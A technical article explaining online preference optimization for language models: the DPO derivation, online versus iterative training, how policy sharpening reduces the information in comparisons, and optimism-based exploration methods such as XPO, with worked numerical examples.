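# Exploration strategies in online preference optimization for language models

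## How language models are trained on comparisons collected during training

Online preference optimization adjusts a language model using judgements about its own answers. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and an update to the parameters makes answers like the chosen one more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated model. The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that developers use to turn a model trained on bulk text into a usable assistant. It uses comparisons instead of absolute scores because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*, raters struggle to put an accurate number on a response but find it easier to choose between two.

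The judge sees only answers that the model writes, so an answer the model almost never writes is almost never judged, however good it might be. Much of the research since 2024 concerns methods that deliberately make the model generate such answers.

### Policies and comparisons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed model from which training starts, usually one already fine-tuned on example conversations. A *comparison*, or preference label, is a judgement of which of two responses is better, and the *labeller* is the person or system that makes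 it.

Nearly all the theory assumes that a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ lies behind the judgements, and that they follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal reward, labellers prefer each one half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, labellers prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Because only the difference matters, the absolute level of reward for a prompt can't be determined from any number of comparisons. The model is used for convenience, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, and may miss much of what people prefer. Because it gives each response a single number, it cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

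### From the training objective to the DPO loss

The aim is a policy that earns high reward without straying too far from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and is zero when the two policies are identical. Its coefficient $\beta$ is called the KL weight. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward estimate is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

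This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy, reweighted by an exponential of the reward. How hard it reweights depends on $\beta$. Take two responses that are equally probable under the reference policy and whose rewards differ by 0.2. At $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up 1.2 times as probable as the other, at $\beta = 0.1$ about 7 times, and at $\beta = 0.01$ about 485 million times. A small KL weight therefore lets the policy go far from where it started, and also lets it concentrate on very few responses.

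Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, so nobody can use the formula directly. The older route was to fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then to optimize the policy against it with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is costly and delicate to tune. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms gives

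$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both responses in a comparison, and since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of rewards, it cancels. What remains is the probability of each label in terms of the policy alone. Choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable then means minimizing

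$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other, and $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ what is left of the reward once the last term has gone. This is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), and minimizing it is ordinary classification.

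The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the *implicit reward*. A policy trained with DPO is also an estimate of the reward, correct at best up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form. Several exploration methods depend on the identity because it lets them add a bonus for untried responses to the loss through the policy's log-probabilities.

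Gradient descent on the loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward of $y_l$ is much higher than that of $y_w$ and close to 0 when it is much lower, so a label that the policy already predicts with confidence barely changes the policy.

### The online loop

DPO as first published trains *offline*, on a fixed dataset whose responses often come from other models. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two resulting mismatches. The dataset may differ from the policy at the outset, and the policy moves further away as it trains. These distances can be very large. Dong and colleagues cite an early Claude model whose average ratio of policy to reference probability passed $e^{25}$, or about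 72 billion, during training.

Online training collects comparisons along the way. In the formal version given by Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Obtain a label for the pair.
3. Add the labelled pair to the data.
4. Fit a new policy to all the data so far, with the DPO loss.

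Guo and colleagues collected new comparisons at every gradient step, which is now the standard meaning of online DPO. At each step, the policy generates two responses to each of 128 prompts, a language model labels the pairs, and the policy takes one gradient step using only those labels. The gradient treats the sampled responses as fixed text and ignores how the parameters affect which responses are sampled, so the update does not reward the policy for producing an informative pair.

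*Iterative DPO* works in a few large batches instead. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides its theoretical basis. The method keeps the policy fixed while a whole batch of labels is collected, then retrains it on everything collected. Dong and colleagues published a recipe based on this method, with three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses at two sampling temperatures (settings that control randomness), a reward model ranks them, and only the best and worst go into the data.

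| | Guo and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues, main experiment | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | PaLM 2-XS | Open-LLaMA-3B | Llama-3-8B |
| New comparisons | 128 per gradient step | 52,000 in all, over three iterations | up to 20,000 per round, three rounds |
| Responses compared | two samples from the current policy | one from the current policy, one from the starting policy | best and worst of several samples |
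| Labeller | a larger language model (PaLM 2-L) | a reward model (UltraRM-13B) | a reward model trained on public datasets |
| Earlier comparisons kept | no | yes | yes |

Iterative training recipes also differ in which model the penalty is measured against. Dong and colleagues start each round from the previous round's weights but keep the original model as the reference policy. Some other recipes update the reference along with the policy. Xiong and colleagues object that the penalty then limits only the change within each round, and that over many rounds the reward comes to dominate.

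All three groups found online data better than offline data, though the strength of their evidence varies. Guo and colleagues tested summarization, where human raters preferred the online model's output in 64% of cases and the offline model's in 8%. Offline DPO began to overfit at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. But the offline runs learned from human labels and the online runs from PaLM 2-L's, so the change of labeller could explain part of the gap. Xiong and colleagues controlled for this by using 77,000 comparisons from the same reward model in both runs, with 52,000 of the online run's collected during training. Average reward was 2.15 for the offline run and 2.67 for the online run. The same reward model also did the scoring, which favours behaviour learned from its labels. With GPT-4 as an outside judge on 100 prompts, the online run still scored 0.65 against offline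 DPO, counting ties as half, and 0.59 on prompts from a different dataset. In the recipe of Dong and colleagues, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, was 22.5% with offline DPO and 31.3% with online training.

### Who labels, and what practice looks like now

Companies have run such loops with human labellers. Xiong and colleagues describe how Anthropic and Meta sent new versions of Claude and Llama 2 to crowdworkers about once a week. They count 1.4 million new comparisons for Llama 2, in addition to 1.5 million from open datasets. Academic groups can't afford this. In research on exploration, the labeller is nearly always a reward model (a language model whose output layer gives a single score) or a general language model instructed to choose between responses. People, if involved at all, only judge the finished policy.

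A reward model that replaces human annotators is trained on older responses, so, as Guo and colleagues point out, it faces the same mismatch as the policy when it labels new ones. Xiong and colleagues similarly consider it second best to human annotators because it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from those older responses. But it is more consistent than people, who agree with one another only about 70% of the time, according to work that Xiong and colleagues cite. When its scores are used to pair the best response with the worst, the response with the higher score always wins, so the labels have none of the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Results obtained with these labels may therefore overstate the performance of methods that are sensitive to noise.

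These papers from 2023 and 2024 introduced the method, and practitioners have since added other techniques around it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes multi-stage pipelines that combine supervised examples and preference optimization with online reinforcement learning, automatic answer checkers, and transfer from stronger teacher models. Online preference optimization is one component of these pipelines. Where a program can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, training can use the result instead of a preference.

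The form and source of the labels have also changed. *G-Core* (2025), a paper on training software, describes the usual workflow as generating responses, scoring them and training on the scores, and notes that generative models that reason before scoring can replace Bradley-Terry reward models. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticizes Guo and colleagues' loop for reducing the labeller's opinion to one binary choice, and has the labelling model give numerical rewards instead. Other researchers have dropped the outside labeller and let the policy's own implicit reward rank its samples, which saves labels but adds no new outside judgement. *SAIL* (2026) applies this approach to image-generating diffusion models, for which good preference data are harder to collect.

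### Passive and deliberate exploration

In the plain online loop, responses vary only because sampling is random, which Xie and colleagues call *passive exploration*. In *deliberate exploration*, some part of the algorithm favours responses because their labels would be informative, even if they are currently estimated to be worse. The best-and-worst selection of Dong and colleagues falls between the two, because it widens the contrast within each pair but can pick only from responses the policy has already sampled.

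What makes a label informative is *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of the uncertainty about the reward that more labels would remove. It is different from noise. If two responses are equally good, labels for them will split evenly for ever, and after a few hundred there is nothing left to learn from the pair. For a reward that is linear in some known features $\phi(x,y)$, Xiong and colleagues use an exact measure:

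$$\big\|\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{past pairs}} (\phi_1 - \phi_2)(\phi_1 - \phi_2)^\top$$

Here $\phi_1 - \phi_2$ is the difference in features within a past pair, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The measure is large when the two responses differ in a direction that earlier comparisons have barely covered, and it shrinks as similar pairs accumulate. With $d$ features, it can be large for only about $d$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. There is no such formula for neural networks. Xiong and colleagues call estimating uncertainty for these networks an open problem, and researchers use substitutes such as the disagreement among several separately trained reward models.

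The classic rule for acting on this uncertainty is *optimism*, which means acting on the most favourable reward estimate that still fits the data. An untried response is then assumed to be as good as the data allow. If it is that good, the policy has found something better, and if it isn't, the label corrects the estimate. Offline training calls for the opposite rule, pessimism, because no new label will arrive to correct an overestimate.

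Theorists measure an algorithm's performance in two ways. *Regret* is the total shortfall against the best policy $\pi^*$ over $T$ rounds, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big]$. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. *Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons an algorithm needs before its policy comes within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. When labels are expensive, sample complexity is the more practical measure, because a poor response during training does little harm if its label improves the final policy.

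Fresh samples remove the mismatch between data and policy, but they don't guarantee that the policy will ever sample the better responses. Xie and colleagues show this in a case with only two possible responses. If the reference policy gives the better one a very small probability, online DPO may not sample it until the number of rounds is exponential in $1/\beta$. Zhao and colleagues describe learning from the policy's own output as mostly redistributing probability among responses already within reach, with new ones becoming reachable only through strong exploration or extra guidance. Exploration can also get harder during training, as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer responses (*sharpening*) and its samples become more alike.

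## Why comparisons teach less as the policy sharpens

The harm from sharpening depends on how much the lost comparisons would have improved the reward estimate. Statisticians measure this improvement with *Fisher information*, which has a short formula for preference labels.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose again that the reward is linear in known features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $\theta$, and let $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(\theta^\top z)$. Let $h$ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is

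$$\ell(\theta) = h \log p + (1-h)\log(1-p)$$

and because the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, its gradient simplifies to $(h-p)\,z$. Fisher information is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself. The features are fixed, and the expected value of $(h-p)^2$ is the variance of a coin toss with probability $p$, so

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h-p)^2\big]\, z z^\top = p(1-p)\, z z^\top$$

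Information from independent comparisons is additive. With many labels, the inverse of the total information approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so more information in a direction means a smaller reward error along it.

The formula has two factors. The outer product $zz^\top$ depends on how different the responses are. If they are the same text, $z$ is zero and the label adds nothing. The other factor, $p(1-p)$, depends on how close the call is, and it falls quickly as the reward gap widens:

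| Reward gap | Better response wins | $p(1-p)$ | Labels needed to match one label on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

(The last column holds the feature difference fixed.) *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the formula to choose pairs for training a reward model. It likens a lopsided comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. This counts against exploration, because a method that makes the policy produce a rare response may use a label on a comparison whose result was predictable, if the response turns out to be plainly bad. The uncertainty measure of Xiong and colleagues contains the same outer products without $p(1-p)$, so it doesn't account for how predictable the result is.

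The two factors also work against each other, because responses with very different features tend to have different rewards. With a single feature, the information is $z^2 p(1-p)$. For a given weight, it peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. An exact tie gives no information in this case, because it requires identical features. With many features, two responses can differ widely and still be about equally good. For a given size of difference, such pairs are the best to label, for example two good answers that approach the prompt in different ways.

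Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, go further in favoring close pairs. They aim to predict the winner of every pair correctly, so a pair needs no more labels once the confidence interval for its reward gap lies entirely above zero, even if that interval is wide, while a pair with a narrower interval that includes zero still needs them. Their criterion therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its reward gap. Predicting winners is a different task from training a policy, but the two are similar when the KL weight is small, because the sign of even a small gap then largely determines which response gets the probability.

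However, the $p$ in the formula is the true probability, which nobody knows before labelling, so Shen and colleagues substitute the current model's estimate. That estimate may be badly wrong for a kind of response that no one has labelled, and a pair that looks one-sided may be close or even go the other way. The formula is therefore an argument against sampling responses already known to be bad, but a much weaker one against exploring unfamiliar responses.

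### What sharpening removes

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. A broad policy gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a sharpened one gives them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Two independent draws differ 65.5% of the time under the broad policy and 18.2% under the sharpened one. The share of pairs that include C falls from 43.75% to 1.99%. Out of 1,000 pairs, the expected counts are:

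| Pair | Broad policy | Sharpened policy |
|---|---|---|
| The same response twice | 345 | 818 |
| A and B | 280 | 162 |
| A and C | 200 | 18 |
| B and C | 175 | 2 |

More than four-fifths of the sharpened policy's labels carry no information. The sharpened policy would need about 11,000 pairs to produce as many comparisons of A with C as the broad policy produces in 1,000.

How much losing these comparisons matters depends on C's reward. If it is 4 below A's, the broad policy's 200 comparisons provide only as much information as 14 comparisons between equally good responses, so losing most of them does little harm. If C is as good as A, all 200 count in full.

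At the KL weights people use, sharpening removes good responses as well as bad ones. Suppose the broad policy is the reference policy and $\beta$ is 0.1. By the formula for the optimal policy, the sharpened probabilities are exactly optimal when the rewards of B and C are 0.22 and 0.40 below A's. A labeller who compared A with C would choose A only 60% of the time. For that pair, $p(1-p)$ is 0.24, almost the maximum, but the policy has nearly stopped producing the pair.

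The same formula can be written in terms of preferences. If one of two responses wins with probability $p$ and the reference policy favours neither, the optimal policy makes the winner more probable by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy turns a 60% preference into a 98% share of the probability. At $\beta = 0.01$, a 51% preference is enough. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts the usual range of $\beta$ between these two values. In its example, a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, but the optimal policy still uses one of them nearly all the time. Sharpening is part of the objective, so even a perfectly trained policy would show it.

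Losing a close comparison does little harm on the prompt itself, since the two responses differ little in reward. It does more harm to the estimate of $\theta$, because labels on A and C also help to rank other responses that share their features, including responses to other prompts.

### How long a better response can stay unseen

Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues concerns a single prompt with two responses, $a$ with reward 1 and $b$ with reward 1/2. The reference policy produces $a$ with probability $q = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$. Online DPO labels one pair per round and chooses only between the reference policy and the optimal policy.

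Training starts from the reference policy, so both draws are $b$ with probability $(1-q)^2$. For such a pair the implicit rewards cancel and the DPO loss is $\log 2$ under either candidate policy, so the data can't be used to distinguish them. The proof breaks the tie in favour of the reference policy, and the next round starts from the same policy as the last. The chance that this goes on for $1/(2q)$ rounds is about $1/e$, or 37%.

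During all that time, the policy falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of the objective. Always answering $a$ would raise the expected reward by $(1-q)/2$, which is at least 1/4, and would incur a KL penalty of $\beta\log(1/q) = 1/8$. The number of rounds is half of $e^{1/(8\beta)}$:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Reference probability of the better response | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
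| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | about 134,000 |

The missing comparison would have been a good one. The reward gap between $a$ and $b$ is 0.5, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.235.

The proposition has limited practical implications. It covers only values of $\beta$ below $\tfrac18\log 2$, about 0.087. Xie and colleagues ran their own experiments at 0.1, where the same formula would give fewer than two rounds. These numbers assume rewards of 1 and 1/2, and the corresponding $\beta$ changes in proportion to the reward scale.

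The construction pairs each $\beta$ with its own reference policy, and the rarity of $a$ causes the wait. If the reference policy gave $a$ a probability of 1%, the wait would be 50 rounds for any $\beta$. A small $\beta$ matters because it lets the optimal policy put almost all its probability on a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

The tie-break also matters, because a rule that chose the other candidate whenever the data favoured neither would find $a$ almost at once. Optimistic methods do roughly that. Exploration is feasible here in the formal sense, since the example's *coverability* coefficient, which measures how well a single data distribution could cover every candidate policy, is at most 2. The example has only one prompt, so it excludes generalization, whereas a language model might become more likely to give a good kind of answer because labels on other prompts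 favoured it.

The policy in this proof fails because it never leaves its starting point, not because it sharpens. In a separate claim more relevant to sharpening, Xie and colleagues say that drawing both responses from the current policy can stall exploration at small $\beta$, even when the reference policy covers the good responses well.

### Measured losses of diversity

By 2024 Kirk and colleagues had found that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced this loss of diversity stage by stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every stage of training. Their main measure is the average distance between responses in a sentence-embedding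 space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together.

Three lines of models start from the same base model. *Think* models learn to reason at length before answering, *Instruct* models answer directly, and *RL-Zero* models skip the first two stages and go straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows how many percentage points of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

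| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their diversity by imitating reasoning examples from two teacher models, before preference training began. DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct models, which had more left. The two lines are not independent, because the Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and then recovered some diversity by training on more varied sources. Both DPO stages used fixed datasets, so these figures don't measure an online loop, but they suggest that a loop starting from a model like these would compare rather similar samples from its first round.

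The similarity is easy to miss because the wording stays varied. On story-writing prompts, lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A labeller who judges content would probably see little difference between them. Sixteen samples from the final models are equivalent to about 1.8 distinct responses, compared with 3.4 for the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure is 1.3. A recipe that draws several samples and keeps the best and worst therefore effectively chooses among fewer distinct responses than it draws.

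Part of the lost diversity is harmless. A wrong answer that no longer appears would usually have lost its comparison anyway, and the table of reward gaps shows how little the policy learns from a predictable label. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the harmless part by measuring diversity again among correct answers only. The share of the drop that remained was less than 10% on one coding benchmark (HumanEval), 38% on another (MBPP), 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on prompts with formatting constraints. Most of the narrowing on the coding benchmarks therefore came from removing errors, while most of it on mathematics and formatting prompts occurred among answers that were already correct.

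Diversity is not worth keeping for its own sake. On the story prompts, the final Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a language-model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the diversity but won about half of their comparisons.

Which prompts a policy narrows on may matter more than how much it narrows on average. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracks the number of training questions solved during reinforcement learning. With equal sampling, the trained model at first solved new questions faster than the base model, but it later slowed down and solved fewer in total. If training on each question affected only that question, the trained model should never fall behind. Diversity fell on average across the questions, and it was even lower on the unsolved ones. A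 policy can thus become sharp on prompts where it has not yet found a good answer, because of what it learned on others. That training used no preference labels, so applying the result to comparisons is an inference, but policies trained on comparisons also share parameters across prompts.

### The case for sampling from the current policy

Despite all this, plain online sampling performs well. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using four preference datasets that covered summarization, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. In place of human judges, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the original data and evaluated the finished policies. The offline policies, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from those labels. The online policies learned from a 770-million-parameter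 preference model trained on the same labels, so they had no extra source of ground-truth labels.

Both kinds of policy improved and then got worse as they moved away from the starting model. At the same KL divergence from that model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether more varied data explained the difference. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the order, and trained a new policy on the shuffled pairs. Although the responses and labels were the same, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets. On the chat dataset, it came close to the online policy. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. They also trained the starting model on pairs of responses from a finished online policy. These responses were much better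 than anything the starting model wrote, but training on them improved it only slightly.

The labeled responses therefore need to be varied and also close to what the policy currently produces. This is awkward for exploration methods, because an unusual pair might be very informative about the reward but do little to improve the policy.

A related result shows a limit of using Fisher information to judge preference data. The offline policies picked the preferred response in the original dataset 60–70% of the time, while the online policies did so at or below 50% of the time, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Fisher information measures how precisely the data determine the reward weights in every direction. A policy needs that precision mainly among the responses it might plausibly give, and on-policy sampling collects labels for those responses.

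Tang and colleagues did not compare any methods of deliberate exploration, and they note that they did not use state-of-the-art models. Their results support keeping the labels near the policy, but they don't show whether an online policy would learn more by sampling somewhat outside its mode.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same side. For two independent samples from a policy, the average of $zz^\top$ is twice the covariance of the features under that policy, so the policy's spread determines the first factor of the information. Kim and colleagues define coverage as the smallest number $C$ for which $C$ times this covariance is at least as large, in every direction, as the covariance under the optimal policy. When $C$ is small, the samples vary in the directions in which the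 best responses vary.

With a large enough batch of labels, each update moves the policy closer to the optimal one, where $C$ is lower, and the next batch is then more informative. Some sharpening therefore improves the data. For policies that are linear in the features, the number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as

$$C_* \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \quad\text{online, against at least}\quad \frac{C_*}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{offline}$$

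where $C_*$ is the worst coverage in the region around the optimal policy in which training takes place. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the online requirement and multiplies the offline one by 100. Kim and colleagues observe that results like Proposition 2.1 count the labels needed to find the better response at all, and leave open how fast the error falls after that.

The two results are compatible because the fast rate holds only if each batch is larger than $C_*$. In the worst case, $C_*$ is exponential in the distance between the parameters of the reference and optimal policies, and that distance grows in proportion to $1/\beta$. The long wait in Proposition 2.1 therefore corresponds to a very large first batch here.

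Kim and colleagues also assume that the optimal policy keeps some variance in every feature direction, but a very sharp policy has almost none in some directions. In the three-response example, with one feature per response, the smallest variance (leaving out the direction that shifts all three rewards equally) drops from 0.28 to 0.015 as the policy sharpens. They avoid both this assumption and the coverage term by changing the sampler. Their hybrid method chooses which responses to compare using an experimental design computed before training, and they prove that it converges in two rounds.

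## Optimism as an extra term in the DPO loss

In May 2024, three groups independently published nearly the same method for making a policy try responses that it rarely samples: Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO; Xie and colleagues), Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM; Zhang, Yu and colleagues) and Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues). All three keep the online loop and add one term to the DPO loss.

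The textbook way to be optimistic is to compute a confidence interval for each response's reward and act on its upper end, which is extremely difficult for a network the size of a language model. The three methods instead build on an idea that Kumar and Becker proposed for control problems in 1982, which is to fit the reward to the data as usual but bias the fit towards rewards under which the best achievable value is high. This bias has little effect where the comparisons already determine the reward, because a wrong estimate would fit the labels badly, but it determines the estimate where the comparisons leave the reward uncertain.

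### From a tilted reward fit to a loss on the policy

Cen and colleagues give the most general form. Let $\ell(r)$ be the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under a reward $r$, and let $J(r,\pi)$ be the KL-penalized objective from the first section, computed with that reward. The tilted fit is

$$\min_r \Big\{ \ell(r) - \alpha \max_\pi J(r,\pi) \Big\}$$

where $\alpha > 0$ is the bonus weight.

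As it stands, this objective has no minimum. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged, since it depends only on differences between rewards, but raises the best achievable value by 5. Larger constants would raise that value without limit, without favouring any response over another. To prevent this, Cen and colleagues allow only rewards whose average is zero under a fixed *calibration distribution* $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ over responses.

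The inner maximum looks expensive, but the formula for the optimal policy gives it directly. Rearranged, the formula reads

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log Z(x)$$

Averaged over the optimal policy's own responses, the left side is the best achievable value. But the right side doesn't depend on $y$, so averaging the left side over any other distribution of responses gives the same number. Under $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ the average reward is zero, which leaves

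$$\max_\pi J(r,\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reward has dropped out. Every policy is optimal for some reward that meets the calibration condition, so the search can run over policies directly. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ part is a constant, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

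with the DPO loss summed over the comparisons.

Making ordinary responses less probable encourages exploration because probabilities sum to one, so other responses must become more probable. In DPO, a higher probability relative to the reference policy means a higher estimated reward. If $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is the reference policy, the best achievable value equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This divergence is zero when the policy equals the reference policy, which corresponds to an estimate that all responses are equally good. It grows when some responses are estimated to be far better than average. The KL penalty in the training objective is the reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's own responses. Later work disputes whether the bonus still has its intended effect alongside that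 penalty.

The bonus grows without limit as the probability of even a single calibration response approaches zero. If no comparison involves that response, the DPO loss does not penalize this change. The proofs exclude this case by assumption. Xie and colleagues, for example, consider only policies for which $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})|$ stays below a fixed bound on every response.

### XPO step by step

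XPO starts from the reference policy with no data. Each round $t$ then has three steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response $y_t$ from the current policy $\pi_t$, and one response $\tilde y_t$ from the reference policy.
2. Obtain a label for the pair and add it to the data.
3. Fit the next policy to all the data so far:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} \Big\{ \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \Big\}$$

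After the last round, XPO returns the best policy it has produced, which can be identified using validation data. Setting $\alpha$ to zero recovers online DPO, except that the second response comes from a different source. The first sum is the general bonus with the reference policy as the calibration distribution. It is estimated from the reference responses already in the data, and the factor $\beta$ is absorbed into the weight.

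Xie and colleagues arrive at the term by a different route, which works one response at a time. Let $V^*(x)$ be the best achievable value for a prompt. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$V^*(x) = r^*(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \qquad \text{for every response } y$$

They approximate the value that a candidate policy implies by substituting the candidate for $\pi^*$ on the right side. For a given reference response $\tilde y$, the true reward and the reference probability are fixed, so a candidate that gives $\tilde y$ a lower probability implies a higher value. At $\beta = 0.1$, cutting the probability tenfold raises the implied value by 0.23.

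The identity holds for each response, not only on average, because the state is the text so far, and that text and the chosen token completely determine the next state. This lets the method treat a response as a sequence of token choices without estimating a value after each token. Xie and colleagues don't expect the DPO loss to work unmodified where the next state is partly random, as in a conversation where a user replies between the model's turns.

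### One update on a prompt with three responses

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The first batch of labels contains 20 comparisons of A with B, and each wins ten times. No label involves C. The KL weight is 0.1 and the bonus weight is 0.01.

Suppose there are only four candidate policies. All four imply equal rewards for A and B, as the labels suggest, but different rewards for C. The table shows each policy's loss, leaving out a constant shared by all four. The last two columns add two more comparisons between C and a reference response, in which C either loses both or wins both.

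| Implied reward of C, relative to A and B | Probability of C | DPO loss alone | With the bonus | Then C loses twice | Or C wins twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.02% | 13.86 | 13.86 | 14.89 | 15.69 |
| 0 | 1% | 13.86 | 13.86 | 15.25 | 15.25 |
| +0.4 | 36% | 13.86 | 13.78 | 15.59 | 14.79 |
| +0.8 | 97% | 13.86 | 13.18 | 15.45 | 13.85 |

Without the bonus, the four candidates have the same loss. Gradient descent on the DPO loss would stay at the reference policy because A and B win equally often, and C would still appear in only one sample out of a hundred. With the bonus, the candidate that rates C highest has the lowest loss, so the next policy answers C 97% of the time.

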